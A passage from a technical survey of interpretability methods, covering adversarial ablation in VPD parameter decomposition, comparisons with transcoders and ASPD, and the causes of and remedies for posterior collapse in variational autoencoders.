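An unlimited adversary would reject some good decompositions by exploiting the noise from idle circuits. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with equal probability. With none ablated, most of the noise cancels and the total is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. If the adversary ablates every circuit with a negative contribution, about 5,000 positive ones remain, and they add up to about 5.

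If the output is normally around 1, noise of 0.1 is tolerable but noise of 5 is not. The decomposition could withstand this attack only by marking the inactive circuits as important, so training against an unlimited adversary could push it towards the relabelled model. The problem also grows with the number of circuits, because the adversary increases the noise fivefold with 100 circuits and fiftyfold with 10,000.

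Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary by making it use the same values of $r$ for every text in an evaluation batch. If the signs of the noise vary independently from text to text, no single choice of values works well for the adversary on all of them. With 128 texts, its best shared choice shifts the output by only about 0.35 on average. A systematic flaw, such as two large parts that always cancel, does the same damage in every text, so the adversary can still expose it with shared values.

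During training, each of the 64 places in the batch has its own values of $r$. These values carry over from step to step while the text in each place changes, which also makes it harder to fit them to one text's noise. The graphs of single sentences have no other texts to share masks with, and the adversary controls only the subcomponents that were important somewhere in the full prediction. The others get random masks. This restriction weakens the suspicion that most of the 150 subcomponents for "her" are there only to block noise, but doesn't remove it.

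Sharing doesn't fix every case of excessive strictness. A mechanism may consist of two subcomponents that are useful only together. The adversary can remove one and keep the other, even if a researcher would only remove them together. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components after training, so the grouping can't constrain the adversary during training.

### Results on a small language model

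Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to about 28 million of the 67 million parameters in their four-layer model, leaving out those that convert between tokens and activations. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were still live after training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The 205 that are important at a typical token make up 2.1 per cent of the live subcomponents.

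Some subcomponents are important at almost every token, such as one in the query matrix of the second layer's attention (96.7 per cent of tokens) and one in the key matrix (99.8 per cent). Together, these two direct attention to recent tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had no visible effect. A false account would probably not have predicted this, so the result is good evidence that some subcomponents correspond to real mechanisms.

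The next table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks, with the leftover $\Delta$ removed in every row except the first. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model needed to predict equally well.

| Masks | Prediction loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
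| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running the model on only the subcomponents with importances above 0 raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which leaves it predicting no better than it did after about an eighth of its training. The model does better with random masks than with all the unimportant subcomponents removed, so those subcomponents must still contribute something useful. The method uses 0.1 as a convenient cut-off for importance, since ignoring everything below it does almost no harm.

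The sparse autoencoder that recovered 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute replaced only one layer, whereas VPD decomposes its whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the comparison favourable to VPD, but it is weak because GPT-4 is much larger and late improvements in prediction may take a different share of training in each model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its column so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, and it changed predictions elsewhere in the data less than a conventional fine-tune on ten examples did. A fine-tune on 947 examples did better still. They say they picked this example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so it doesn't show how often such edits succeed.

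### Attacks of 20 to 320 steps

The decomposition withstands short attacks but fails badly under longer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran fresh searches on 128 texts, with masks shared across them, and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than uniform guessing. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives a divergence of about 67 nats.

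These attacks ablate subcomponents only to the extent that the importance network scores them as unimportant. The claim that researchers can ablate them in any combination is false if taken literally, but it may be nearly true for the combinations anyone would want to use, since the random masks do little damage.

Noise could explain part of the failure, but it is less likely to explain all of it because the masks are shared across 128 texts. Applying the masks from one batch to new texts would help distinguish noise from a systematic flaw, because masks that exploit such a flaw should do similar damage on the new texts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible and call their search method relatively primitive. They suggest directing the search towards combinations that are more likely to matter, such as groups of subcomponents that are important together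 on other texts.

### Training without the adversary

To isolate the adversary's effect, Bushnaq and colleagues trained another decomposition with the same settings but no adversarial loss. They compared prediction losses at different values of $r$ and found that the adversary helped most at small values, where little remains of the unimportant subcomponents. They also report that an attack can make reconstruction worse than random if the decomposition was trained without the adversarial loss.

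The pattern at small $r$ may arise because training on random masks almost never tests what happens when nearly all the unimportant subcomponents are off at once. Random masks draw a separate $r$ for each subcomponent, and with 10,000 subcomponents the average is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. An adversary can reach low values of $r$ if the model performs badly there, but so could a random procedure that sometimes drew low values for all the subcomponents together. That procedure would be a fairer comparison for the adversary than independent random masks, though it would be less likely than the adversary to find the selective combinations that broke the small graphs for "her".

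The control run therefore shows that the adversarial loss improves on SPD's kind of sampling in this model. It is weaker evidence that the improvement requires an adversary.

### Spare capacity

If VPD were creating narrow parts to fit particular inputs, as in the lookup table, more capacity should lead to more live subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The live count stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. For these runs, they counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, so the counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier 9,972.

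VPD was compared with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several. When the transcoders grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion. The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed flat, and this result is more convincing because VPD's frequency penalty rewards dividing a subcomponent into more specialized ones.

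Comparing directions gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the large one, as one would expect if they had split. For VPD subcomponents, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But VPD runs agree only moderately even when just the random seed differs, so few subcomponents would have several matches whether or not they had split.

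Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same flat count in every model they decomposed with VPD or SPD, and SPD uses only random masks, so the adversary isn't necessary for this result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* showed some spurious splitting when the importance penalty was too strong, but this largely disappeared when the masks could no longer become negative.

### A comparison with transcoders

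VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but it had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too.

When transcoders replace several layers at once, each can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders before it. Transcoders can also replace one layer at a time. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose with per-layer transcoders.

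| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors |
| Earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, all four layers together |

VPD's advantage is that its loss rose by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.42, under all three tests. When transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for, VPD has no clear lead, and with clean inputs the transcoders do better. But a transcoder that fails when its inputs become more accurate must have learned to compensate for other transcoders' errors, which the original layer doesn't do.

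Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the stability to the varied masks in training and to VPD keeping the model's own architecture. Neither reason depends specifically on the adversary, so an SPD-style decomposition might be just as stable.

### Larger models

VPD's developers have not tested it on models of practical size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the largest models studied with parameter decomposition have about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published sparse dictionaries. Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train it.

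One way to reduce the computation is to look only for the mechanisms a network uses to process a chosen kind of text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) alternates between batches of target and other text, and doubles the importance penalty on the other text. It keeps VPD's persistent adversary but shares the values of $r$ across each batch during training as well, which should make it harder for the adversary to exploit noise. It also keeps the random loss to help early in training, and gradually shrinks subcomponents that never become important.

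*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), a more critical follow-up, argues that the final predictions provide too weak a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Its method, ASPD, trains subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. It also ties each subcomponent to a latent in a sparse dictionary of the model's activations, so that the subcomponent is on exactly when that latent is active.

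They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, using an intruder test. A language model sees four examples that activate one subcomponent and one that activates another, and must pick the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20, which is chance level. VPD's subcomponents also fired on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 between pairs, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved both measures, but ASPD remained ahead.

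VPD seems to have collapsed here despite its adversary. In a similar test on their own small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD about as coherent as ordinary transcoders once they ignored importances below 0.1. The difference could come from the weak training signal or from tuning, since VPD is sensitive to several settings and its developers expect larger models to need a stronger adversary and a larger importance network.

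Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's ablation losses to ASPD, but dropped them after mixed or negative results. This leaves ASPD with less protection against false explanations. Its reconstruction loss tests only the case in which every inactive subcomponent is completely off, and its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original weights. The intruder test can't reveal this kind of problem, because it measures whether a subcomponent fires on similar inputs, not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do check some subcomponents by editing the model's weights, which is better evidence for those subcomponents.

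## Why variational autoencoders stop using their latents

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a set of numbers called latents. In posterior collapse, some or all of the latents stop carrying information. Collapse is easier to analyse than the failures of interpretability methods because a simple version of the VAE has an exact solution. Researchers have proposed several causes of collapse, which don't all work by the same mechanism.

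### The training bound

The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a standard normal for each latent. The decoder $p(x\mid z)$ turns a code into a distribution over examples. The encoder $q(z\mid x)$ turns an example into a distribution over codes, usually a normal with its own mean and variance for each latent.

Training should make the data probable, but computing $p(x)$ exactly requires averaging over every possible code. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, derive the usual substitute from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

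$$\log p(x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $p(x,z)=p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$, the right-hand side splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The second term is the charge for using the code. Averaged over the data, it is the rate, so training maximizes reconstruction minus rate.

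The bound also equals $\log p(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x))$, where $p(z\mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the prior and decoder together imply for $x$. So the bound is lower than the log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior.

If the encoder outputs the prior for every example, the rate is zero and the decoder receives only noise. A decoder that can model the data by itself can ignore this noise without modeling the data any worse. The true posterior then also equals the prior, so the encoder's output matches it exactly.

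For example, suppose $x$ is a fair coin flip and the code is also either heads or tails, with equal probability under the prior. In the last row, the encoder copies $x$ correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to the side given by the code.

| Code | Reconstruction | Rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Exact copy of $x$ | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
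| Copy with mismatched encoder and decoder | −0.54 | 0.19 | −0.74 |

The empty code and the exact copy tie for the best possible score, and the mismatched code scores worse than no code at all. This tie doesn't occur in natural language autoencoders. Their objective has no comparable penalty for information, so an empty explanation would score an FVE of 0.

### Measuring collapse

A latent's own rate is the simplest measure. If the encoder gives the latent a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $s^2$ on some input, its divergence from a standard normal prior is

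$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\big)$$

This divergence is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $s^2=1$. In the main results of *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) count a latent as collapsed if the divergence is below 0.01 nats on at least 99 per cent of inputs. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) object that no single threshold suits a whole data set, because some inputs need much more information in the code than others.

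Another measure, from Burda and colleagues, is the number of active units. A latent is active if the variance of its mean $\mu$ across inputs is above 0.01.

Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about which input produced it. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, compute it as

$$I(x;z)=\text{rate}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

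where $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's distributions over the whole data set. Mutual information can't exceed the rate, as *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also points out, because the subtracted term is never negative.

These measures can disagree. An encoder that gives every input a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 has a rate of 2 nats but zero mutual information, because its code distribution is the same for every input. He et al. found a milder case when they phased in the rate penalty on Yelp reviews, where the rate rose early in training but mutual information stayed small. The count of active units can also mislead. A latent whose mean is 0.11 on half the inputs and −0.11 on the rest counts as active but carries only about 0.006 nats of information about the input.

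Estimates of mutual information also have a ceiling. Song and colleagues compared many VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The share of active latents ranged from 13 to 95 per cent and the rate from 6.9 to 67.4 nats, yet the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.77 and 3.99. Such estimates usually compare each input's code with the codes of a limited batch of inputs, and telling 50 inputs apart takes only $\ln 50$, or 3.91 nats. The estimates therefore probably varied so little because of the estimator, not the codes.

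### A decoder that can do without the code

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) gave an early detailed account of collapse. They hoped that a VAE's code would capture properties of a whole sentence, such as its topic and style. Their decoder predicted each word from the code and the words before it. In almost all training runs, the encoder ended up outputting the prior for every sentence, and the VAE behaved like an ordinary language model.

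Such a decoder doesn't need the code, because the probability of any sentence is a product of next-word probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A sufficiently flexible decoder can model the data without the latent code $z$. Earlier image VAEs had much weaker decoders that predicted each pixel independently given $z$, so they needed $z$ to represent any relationship between pixels.

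Bowman and colleagues tested how the decoder affects a VAE's use of its code on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. An ordinary language model had a test loss of 100. With special measures to prevent collapse, the VAE kept a rate of 2 nats but had a loss of 101, so using the code brought no benefit. When they hid the earlier words from both models, the language model's loss rose to 135, while the VAE's rose to 125 and its rate to 15 nats. The same architecture thus used its code much more when the decoder had no other source of information. The VAE's losses are upper limits because they come from the training bound, so its true advantage in the second test may be larger.

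This could still be a tie that training happens to resolve in favor of the empty code. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that in practice the empty code wins outright. They treat the VAE as a way of compressing data, in which the average message length is the negative of the bound. That length is at least

$$H(\text{data})+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x))\big]$$

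The entropy $H(\text{data})$ doesn't depend on the code. The mismatch is zero for an empty code but usually positive for an informative one, because true posteriors have complicated shapes that a simple encoder can't reproduce. A decoder that can model the data without the code therefore reaches a lower loss by ignoring it, even under perfect optimisation. In the coin example, the mismatch is the 0.04-nat difference between the mismatched code and the other two.

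A strong decoder leads to collapse because the degenerate solution, which ignores the latents, ties for the best score if the encoder is perfect and has the best score outright if it is not. A small penalty for mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior could also explain why standard training produced a code with no information every time in the experiment by Alemi and colleagues. Results from Burda and colleagues offer some support, since their VAEs learned to use more latents when trained with a tighter bound, which penalizes mismatch less.

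The training score is a poor guide to which solution a model has reached. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compared two image models whose decoders predict each pixel from earlier ones. They scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, a difference of less than 1 per cent, but one decoder was about six times as sensitive to its latent code as the other.

### An encoder that lags behind

He et al. argue that many VAEs collapse because the encoder learns more slowly than the decoder. At the start of training, the code is independent of the data under both the encoder and the true posterior. If the decoder then begins to use the code, the true posterior changes. Until the encoder catches up, the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior lowers the bound, and the easiest way to reduce that mismatch may be for the decoder to stop using the code.

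In the coin example, suppose the decoder begins to give a probability of 0.6 to the side the code shows, while the encoder still tosses a fair coin. The bound falls from −0.693 to −0.714, so gradient descent moves the decoder back to 0.5. With the decoder at 0.5, gradient descent doesn't move the encoder either, because any information the encoder sent would add to the rate without improving reconstruction. A selector and a predictor interlock in a similar way.

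To watch this happen, He and colleagues generated sequences from a known model and trained a VAE with a single latent. For 500 examples, they tracked the means of the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Both began near zero. The true posterior's means then spread out, which showed that the decoder had started to use the latent, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Eventually the true posterior's means returned to zero.

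They then let the encoder take many steps for each decoder step, without changing the architecture or the training bound. On text from Yahoo and Yelp, ordinary training gave a rate of zero and no active latents. With the extra encoder steps, the rate was 5.6 nats on Yahoo, with about eight of the 32 latents active, and 3.4 nats on Yelp, with about seven active. The extra steps usually stopped within five passes through the data, and the latents stayed in use when ordinary training resumed. A solution that uses the latents can therefore be stable under the ordinary objective, and whether training reaches it depends on the early stages of training.

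Training appears to stop at a degenerate solution even though a better one exists. The estimated loss on new text was lower with the faster encoder, at 328.2 against 329.0 on Yahoo and 356.9 against 358.3 on Yelp. But these estimates follow the true likelihood more closely than the training bound does. The bound, which training maximizes, also penalizes encoder mismatch, so the informative solution could model the data better and still score no higher on it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the encoder's speed matters than that the informative solution has the better training score.

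On a dataset of handwritten characters, ordinary training with a strong decoder still left a rate of 1.51 nats and three active latents. So a slow encoder and a strong decoder don't always make the model ignore its latents completely.

### When the likelihood itself favors an empty latent

Lucas and colleagues show that collapse can happen without the rate penalty, which many explanations blame because it penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior. They study a linear VAE, in which the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix and adds normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This model is equivalent to probabilistic principal component analysis, whose best solution has a known formula.

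Each latent can describe one principal direction of the data. Suppose the data have variance $\lambda$ along that direction and the decoder gives the latent a weight of $w$. The model then predicts a variance of $w^2+\sigma^2$, and up to a constant the average log-likelihood is

$$-\frac12\left[\ln(w^2+\sigma^2)+\frac{\lambda}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right]$$

This is highest when the predicted variance equals $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\sigma^2$, the best weight satisfies $w^2=\lambda-\sigma^2$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the noise alone makes the predicted variance too large, and using the latent makes the fit worse, so the best weight is zero and the latent collapses.

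For a latent that survives, the encoder's variance is $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and its mean varies across inputs with variance $1-\sigma^2/\lambda$. Substituting these into the formula for the divergence gives an average rate of

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}$$

The table applies these formulas to data with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 in three directions, when the decoder's noise variance is 0.5.

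| Data variance | Squared weight | Encoder variance | Variance of means | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the noise variance to 2 leaves only the latent for the direction of largest variance active, with a rate of 0.35 nats. At a noise variance of 5, all three latents collapse. This happens even though no decoder in this example is strong and the encoder matches the true posterior exactly.

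With the noise variance fixed at 0.5, the best-scoring solution includes the collapsed latent. Giving the smallest direction a squared weight of 0.25, for instance, would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.12 nats. Lucas and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, the training bound has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks, so the rate penalty adds none. If training can also adjust the noise variance, the collapsed solutions are generally no longer local maxima, because lowering the noise improves the fit and lets the model use more latents.

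Deep VAEs behave similarly but are harder to train. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, either keeping the noise variance fixed or learning it from the same starting value. The last column gives the training bound for the models with learned variance, and a higher bound is better.

| Starting noise variance | Collapsed, variance fixed | Collapsed, variance adjustable | Bound, variance adjustable |
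|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% | −1,022.2 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% | −1,011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% | −1,025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% | −1,030.6 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% | −1,038.7 |

The adjustable versions all ended with noise variances between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed latents ranged from 23 to 74 per cent. The starting point must therefore have affected where training stopped, which the linear theory doesn't predict. Almost half the latents had collapsed in the best-scoring version, so preventing every latent from collapsing isn't necessarily an improvement, at least by the model's own objective.

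### A threshold for complete collapse

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to non-linear VAEs with normal decoder noise. They test whether any small change to the encoder and decoder of a completely collapsed model would raise the bound. If the noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, no small change raises it, so the collapsed state is stable. In the worked example, the threshold is 4.

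They call this a phase transition, by analogy with the sudden changes of state in physics, though the rate falls continuously to zero at the threshold and then stays there. In the linear example, the total rate is 0.013 nats at a noise variance of 3.9 and zero at 4 and above.

In their experiments, the rate reached zero close to the predicted point. The threshold was 1 for synthetic data and 23.78 for small greyscale photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, they used a convolutional network, kept the noise variance at 1 and increased the weight on the rate penalty instead, which has an equivalent effect. Collapse occurred near the predicted weight of 22.15. The latents also seemed to collapse one after another, as they do in the linear model.

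The criterion's derivation treats the data as normally distributed and tests only small changes from the collapsed state. Suppose a single measurement is almost always 0, but is 10 in one case in a thousand and −10 equally often. Its variance is 0.2, so with a noise variance of 0.5 the collapsed state is stable. But a non-linear VAE that used its latent to flag the rare cases would raise the bound by about 0.17 nats. Above the threshold, the collapsed state gives the highest bound for normal data, but for other data it may only be a place where training gets stuck. The criterion also doesn't cover text models, where collapse is often most severe.

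### Codes that make no difference to the likelihood

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, offer a more general account. A latent is non-identifiable if changing its value doesn't change the probability of the data. They prove that this is true exactly when the true posterior equals the prior. The proof needs only Bayes' rule:

$$p(z\mid x)\propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$$

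The posterior $p(z\mid x)$ equals the prior $p(z)$ for every $x$ if and only if $p(x\mid z)$ is the same for every $z$.

Their main example is a VAE whose latent takes one of two values, fit to data that come from two clusters. The decoder is flexible enough to produce any distribution. One solution gives each cluster its own value of the latent. Another makes both values produce the same mixture of the two clusters. Both fit the data perfectly and have the same likelihood, but the second is degenerate because its latent carries no information about which cluster an example came from.

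Posterior collapse can occur without neural networks or approximate encoders. Wang and colleagues fitted probabilistic principal component analysis with a sampling method that uses no encoder. As they increased the decoder's noise, the likelihood varied less with the latents, and at a noise standard deviation of 1.5 the posterior had collapsed.

The theorem describes collapse more than it explains it, because a likelihood that doesn't depend on the latent nearly means the same thing as data that contain no information about the latent. The theorem doesn't predict which of two equally good solutions training will reach. It also concerns the true posterior, so it doesn't cover cases where only the encoder collapses, as in the early stages of the experiment by He and colleagues.

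An identifiable latent can still carry almost no information. In the linear model, a decoder weight of 0.01 makes the latent identifiable, because each value of the latent produces a slightly different distribution. But with a noise variance of 0.5, the latent carries only about 0.0001 nats. Song and colleagues similarly object that guaranteeing identifiability rules out only the extreme form of collapse.

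Collapse can also be the right result. If the same two-cluster VAE receives data from a single cluster, both values of its latent describe that cluster, so the posterior equals the prior. A count of collapsed latents therefore shows how much structure a model has missed only if the researcher knows how much the data contain.

### Latents that drift towards the prior

Demisse examines how individual latents collapse during training. The rate penalty pushes the encoder's standard deviation $s$ for each latent towards 1, with a force of $1/s-s$. Reconstruction pushes the other way, since less noise gives the decoder a clearer code. But the decoder learns to rely less on a very noisy latent, so the push from reconstruction weakens as $s$ approaches 1. If it weakens faster than the push from the penalty, the latent collapses.

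Suppose the push from reconstruction is $10(1-s)^2$, an invented formula with the required shape.

| Standard deviation | Push from reconstruction | Push from the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | $s$ falls |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 | $s$ rises |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.02 | $s$ rises |

The forces balance at about 0.13 and 0.77. A latent that starts below 0.77 settles at 0.13 and remains useful, while one that starts above it drifts to 1 and collapses. Two latents that could have been equally useful can therefore end up in opposite states, so the problem is mainly that training stops in the wrong place.

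Demisse adds a second cause, called the information gap. The encoder may compute something useful about the input, but random sampling of the code hides part of it. If a latent's mean varies across inputs with variance $S$ and the sampling noise has standard deviation $s$, roughly $\tfrac12\ln(1+S/s^2)$ nats of information get through. With $S=0.5$, this is about 0.55 nats when $s=0.5$ but only 0.20 nats when $s=1$. With less information, the decoder relies on the latent less, so reconstruction puts even less pressure on the encoder to keep the latent informative.

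If this account is right, latents should separate into two groups, and Demisse found this pattern in a standard VAE with 30 latents on black-and-white MNIST images. Sixteen latents collapsed, with standard deviations close to 1, while the other 14 had much lower standard deviations. Some of the collapsed latents may have been no loss, because parts of the images, such as the corners, carry no information.

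The predicted tipping point is less reliable. In the idealized theory, a latent collapses when the push from reconstruction is weaker than the push from the penalty, so the critical ratio between them is 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio that best separated active from collapsed latents was about 0.006. That cut-off classified 99.8 per cent of latents correctly, so the ratio indicates collapse well, but researchers would have to find the cut-off again for each model and data set.

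## Remedies for posterior collapse and their counterparts in interpretability

Researchers have found many ways to keep a VAE's latents in use, and few of them need an adversary. Several have close counterparts in interpretability, but a remedy should carry over only where the interpretability method fails for the same reason as the VAE.

*A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) compared several remedies on the Penn Treebank, using VAEs with 32 latents. In the table, the total loss is the reconstruction loss plus the rate, so it is the negative of the training bound. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each word, using a closer estimate of the likelihood than the bound. Lower is better for total loss, reconstruction loss and perplexity. The free-bits rows have a target rate of 3 nats.

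| Training method | Rate | Active latents | Reconstruction loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0 | 101.27 | 101.27 | 101.39 |
| Annealing | 0.00 | 0 | 101.28 | 101.28 | 101.40 |
| Cyclical annealing | 1.37 | 5 | 101.85 | 103.22 | 108.97 |
| Extra encoder updates | 0.93 | 4 | 100.26 | 101.19 | 99.83 |
| Free bits for each latent | 2.96 | 32 | 99.94 | 102.90 | 100.50 |
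| Free bits for the whole code | 2.95 | 3 | 98.52 | 101.48 | 99.62 |
| Encoder pretraining | 0.00 | 0 | 101.46 | 101.46 | 102.26 |
| Pretraining and annealing | 1.01 | 2 | 99.67 | 100.68 | 97.74 |
| Pretraining, annealing and free bits | 3.85 | 32 | 97.71 | 101.56 | 96.75 |

Two of the models with informative codes have a lower total loss than the collapsed model, so ordinary training did not reach the lowest achievable loss. But the model with the best perplexity has a higher total loss than the collapsed model. Li and colleagues conclude that the training bound is a poor guide to how well a VAE models text.

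### Annealing the rate penalty

Bowman and colleagues introduced KL annealing, which multiplies the rate by a weight $\beta$ that starts at 0 and rises to 1. In the simplest version, each training step adds a small constant:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\min(1,\;\beta_t+\varepsilon)$$

KL annealing aims to let the encoder learn something useful before the KL penalty takes full effect. In reported runs, the KL divergence typically jumped early in training, fell as the penalty took effect, and then rose slowly. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) notes that the method often works but has no theoretical guarantee.

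Annealing fails when the full objective leads back to collapse. It made no difference in the table. Lucas and colleagues found that it reduced collapse for a while, but the latents collapsed again unless training could also adjust the decoder's noise variance. This fits their linear theory, in which the best solution includes an empty latent when the noise variance is fixed at a high value, whatever the annealing schedule.

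Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, repeat the process several times, with four cycles by default. With 40,000 training steps, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for the next 5,000, and drops back to 0. They argue that a text decoder learns to rely on the previous words because early codes are poor. Each restart lets the decoder train on the better codes from the previous cycle.

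On the Penn Treebank, the cyclical schedule raised the rate from 0.91 to 1.96 nats and slightly improved the bound. In a model of telephone conversations, the rate rose from 0.27 to 4.10. When $\beta$ rose only once, the model answered a remark about universities with variations on "i'm not sure", while the cyclical version gave varied replies. Li and colleagues had less success. Their cyclical run had the worst perplexity in the table, and the rate was zero when they used plain stochastic gradient descent.

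Keeping $\beta$ low permanently raises the rate, but it also raises the total loss. When Fu and colleagues let $\beta$ rise only once and stopped it at 0.5, the rate reached 9.6 nats and the total loss increased from 102.6 to 107.0.

Interpretability researchers often raise an SAE's sparsity penalty gradually, so that latents don't die before they learn a useful direction. This closely matches KL annealing, because both keep training from getting stuck in a poor solution. Neither method can prevent a degenerate solution that lowers the final loss, as absorption does in an SAE.

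The p-annealing in VPD is a looser match because it changes the penalty's shape, not its weight. The starting points also differ, since a VAE without its rate penalty is an ordinary autoencoder, which uses its code heavily, while VPD without its importance penalty can settle on the relabelled model. Relaxing the penalty for too long therefore moves VPD towards a degenerate explanation.

### Free bits and guaranteed rates

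Free bits, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), give each latent an allowance. The encoder pays the same charge for any rate up to a floor $\tau$, so the objective becomes

$$\text{reconstruction}-\sum_j\max(\tau,\;\text{rate}_j)$$

where each rate is an average over a batch of inputs. The paper's explanation for collapse is that reconstruction exerts only a weak pull early in training, and the penalty overwhelms it.

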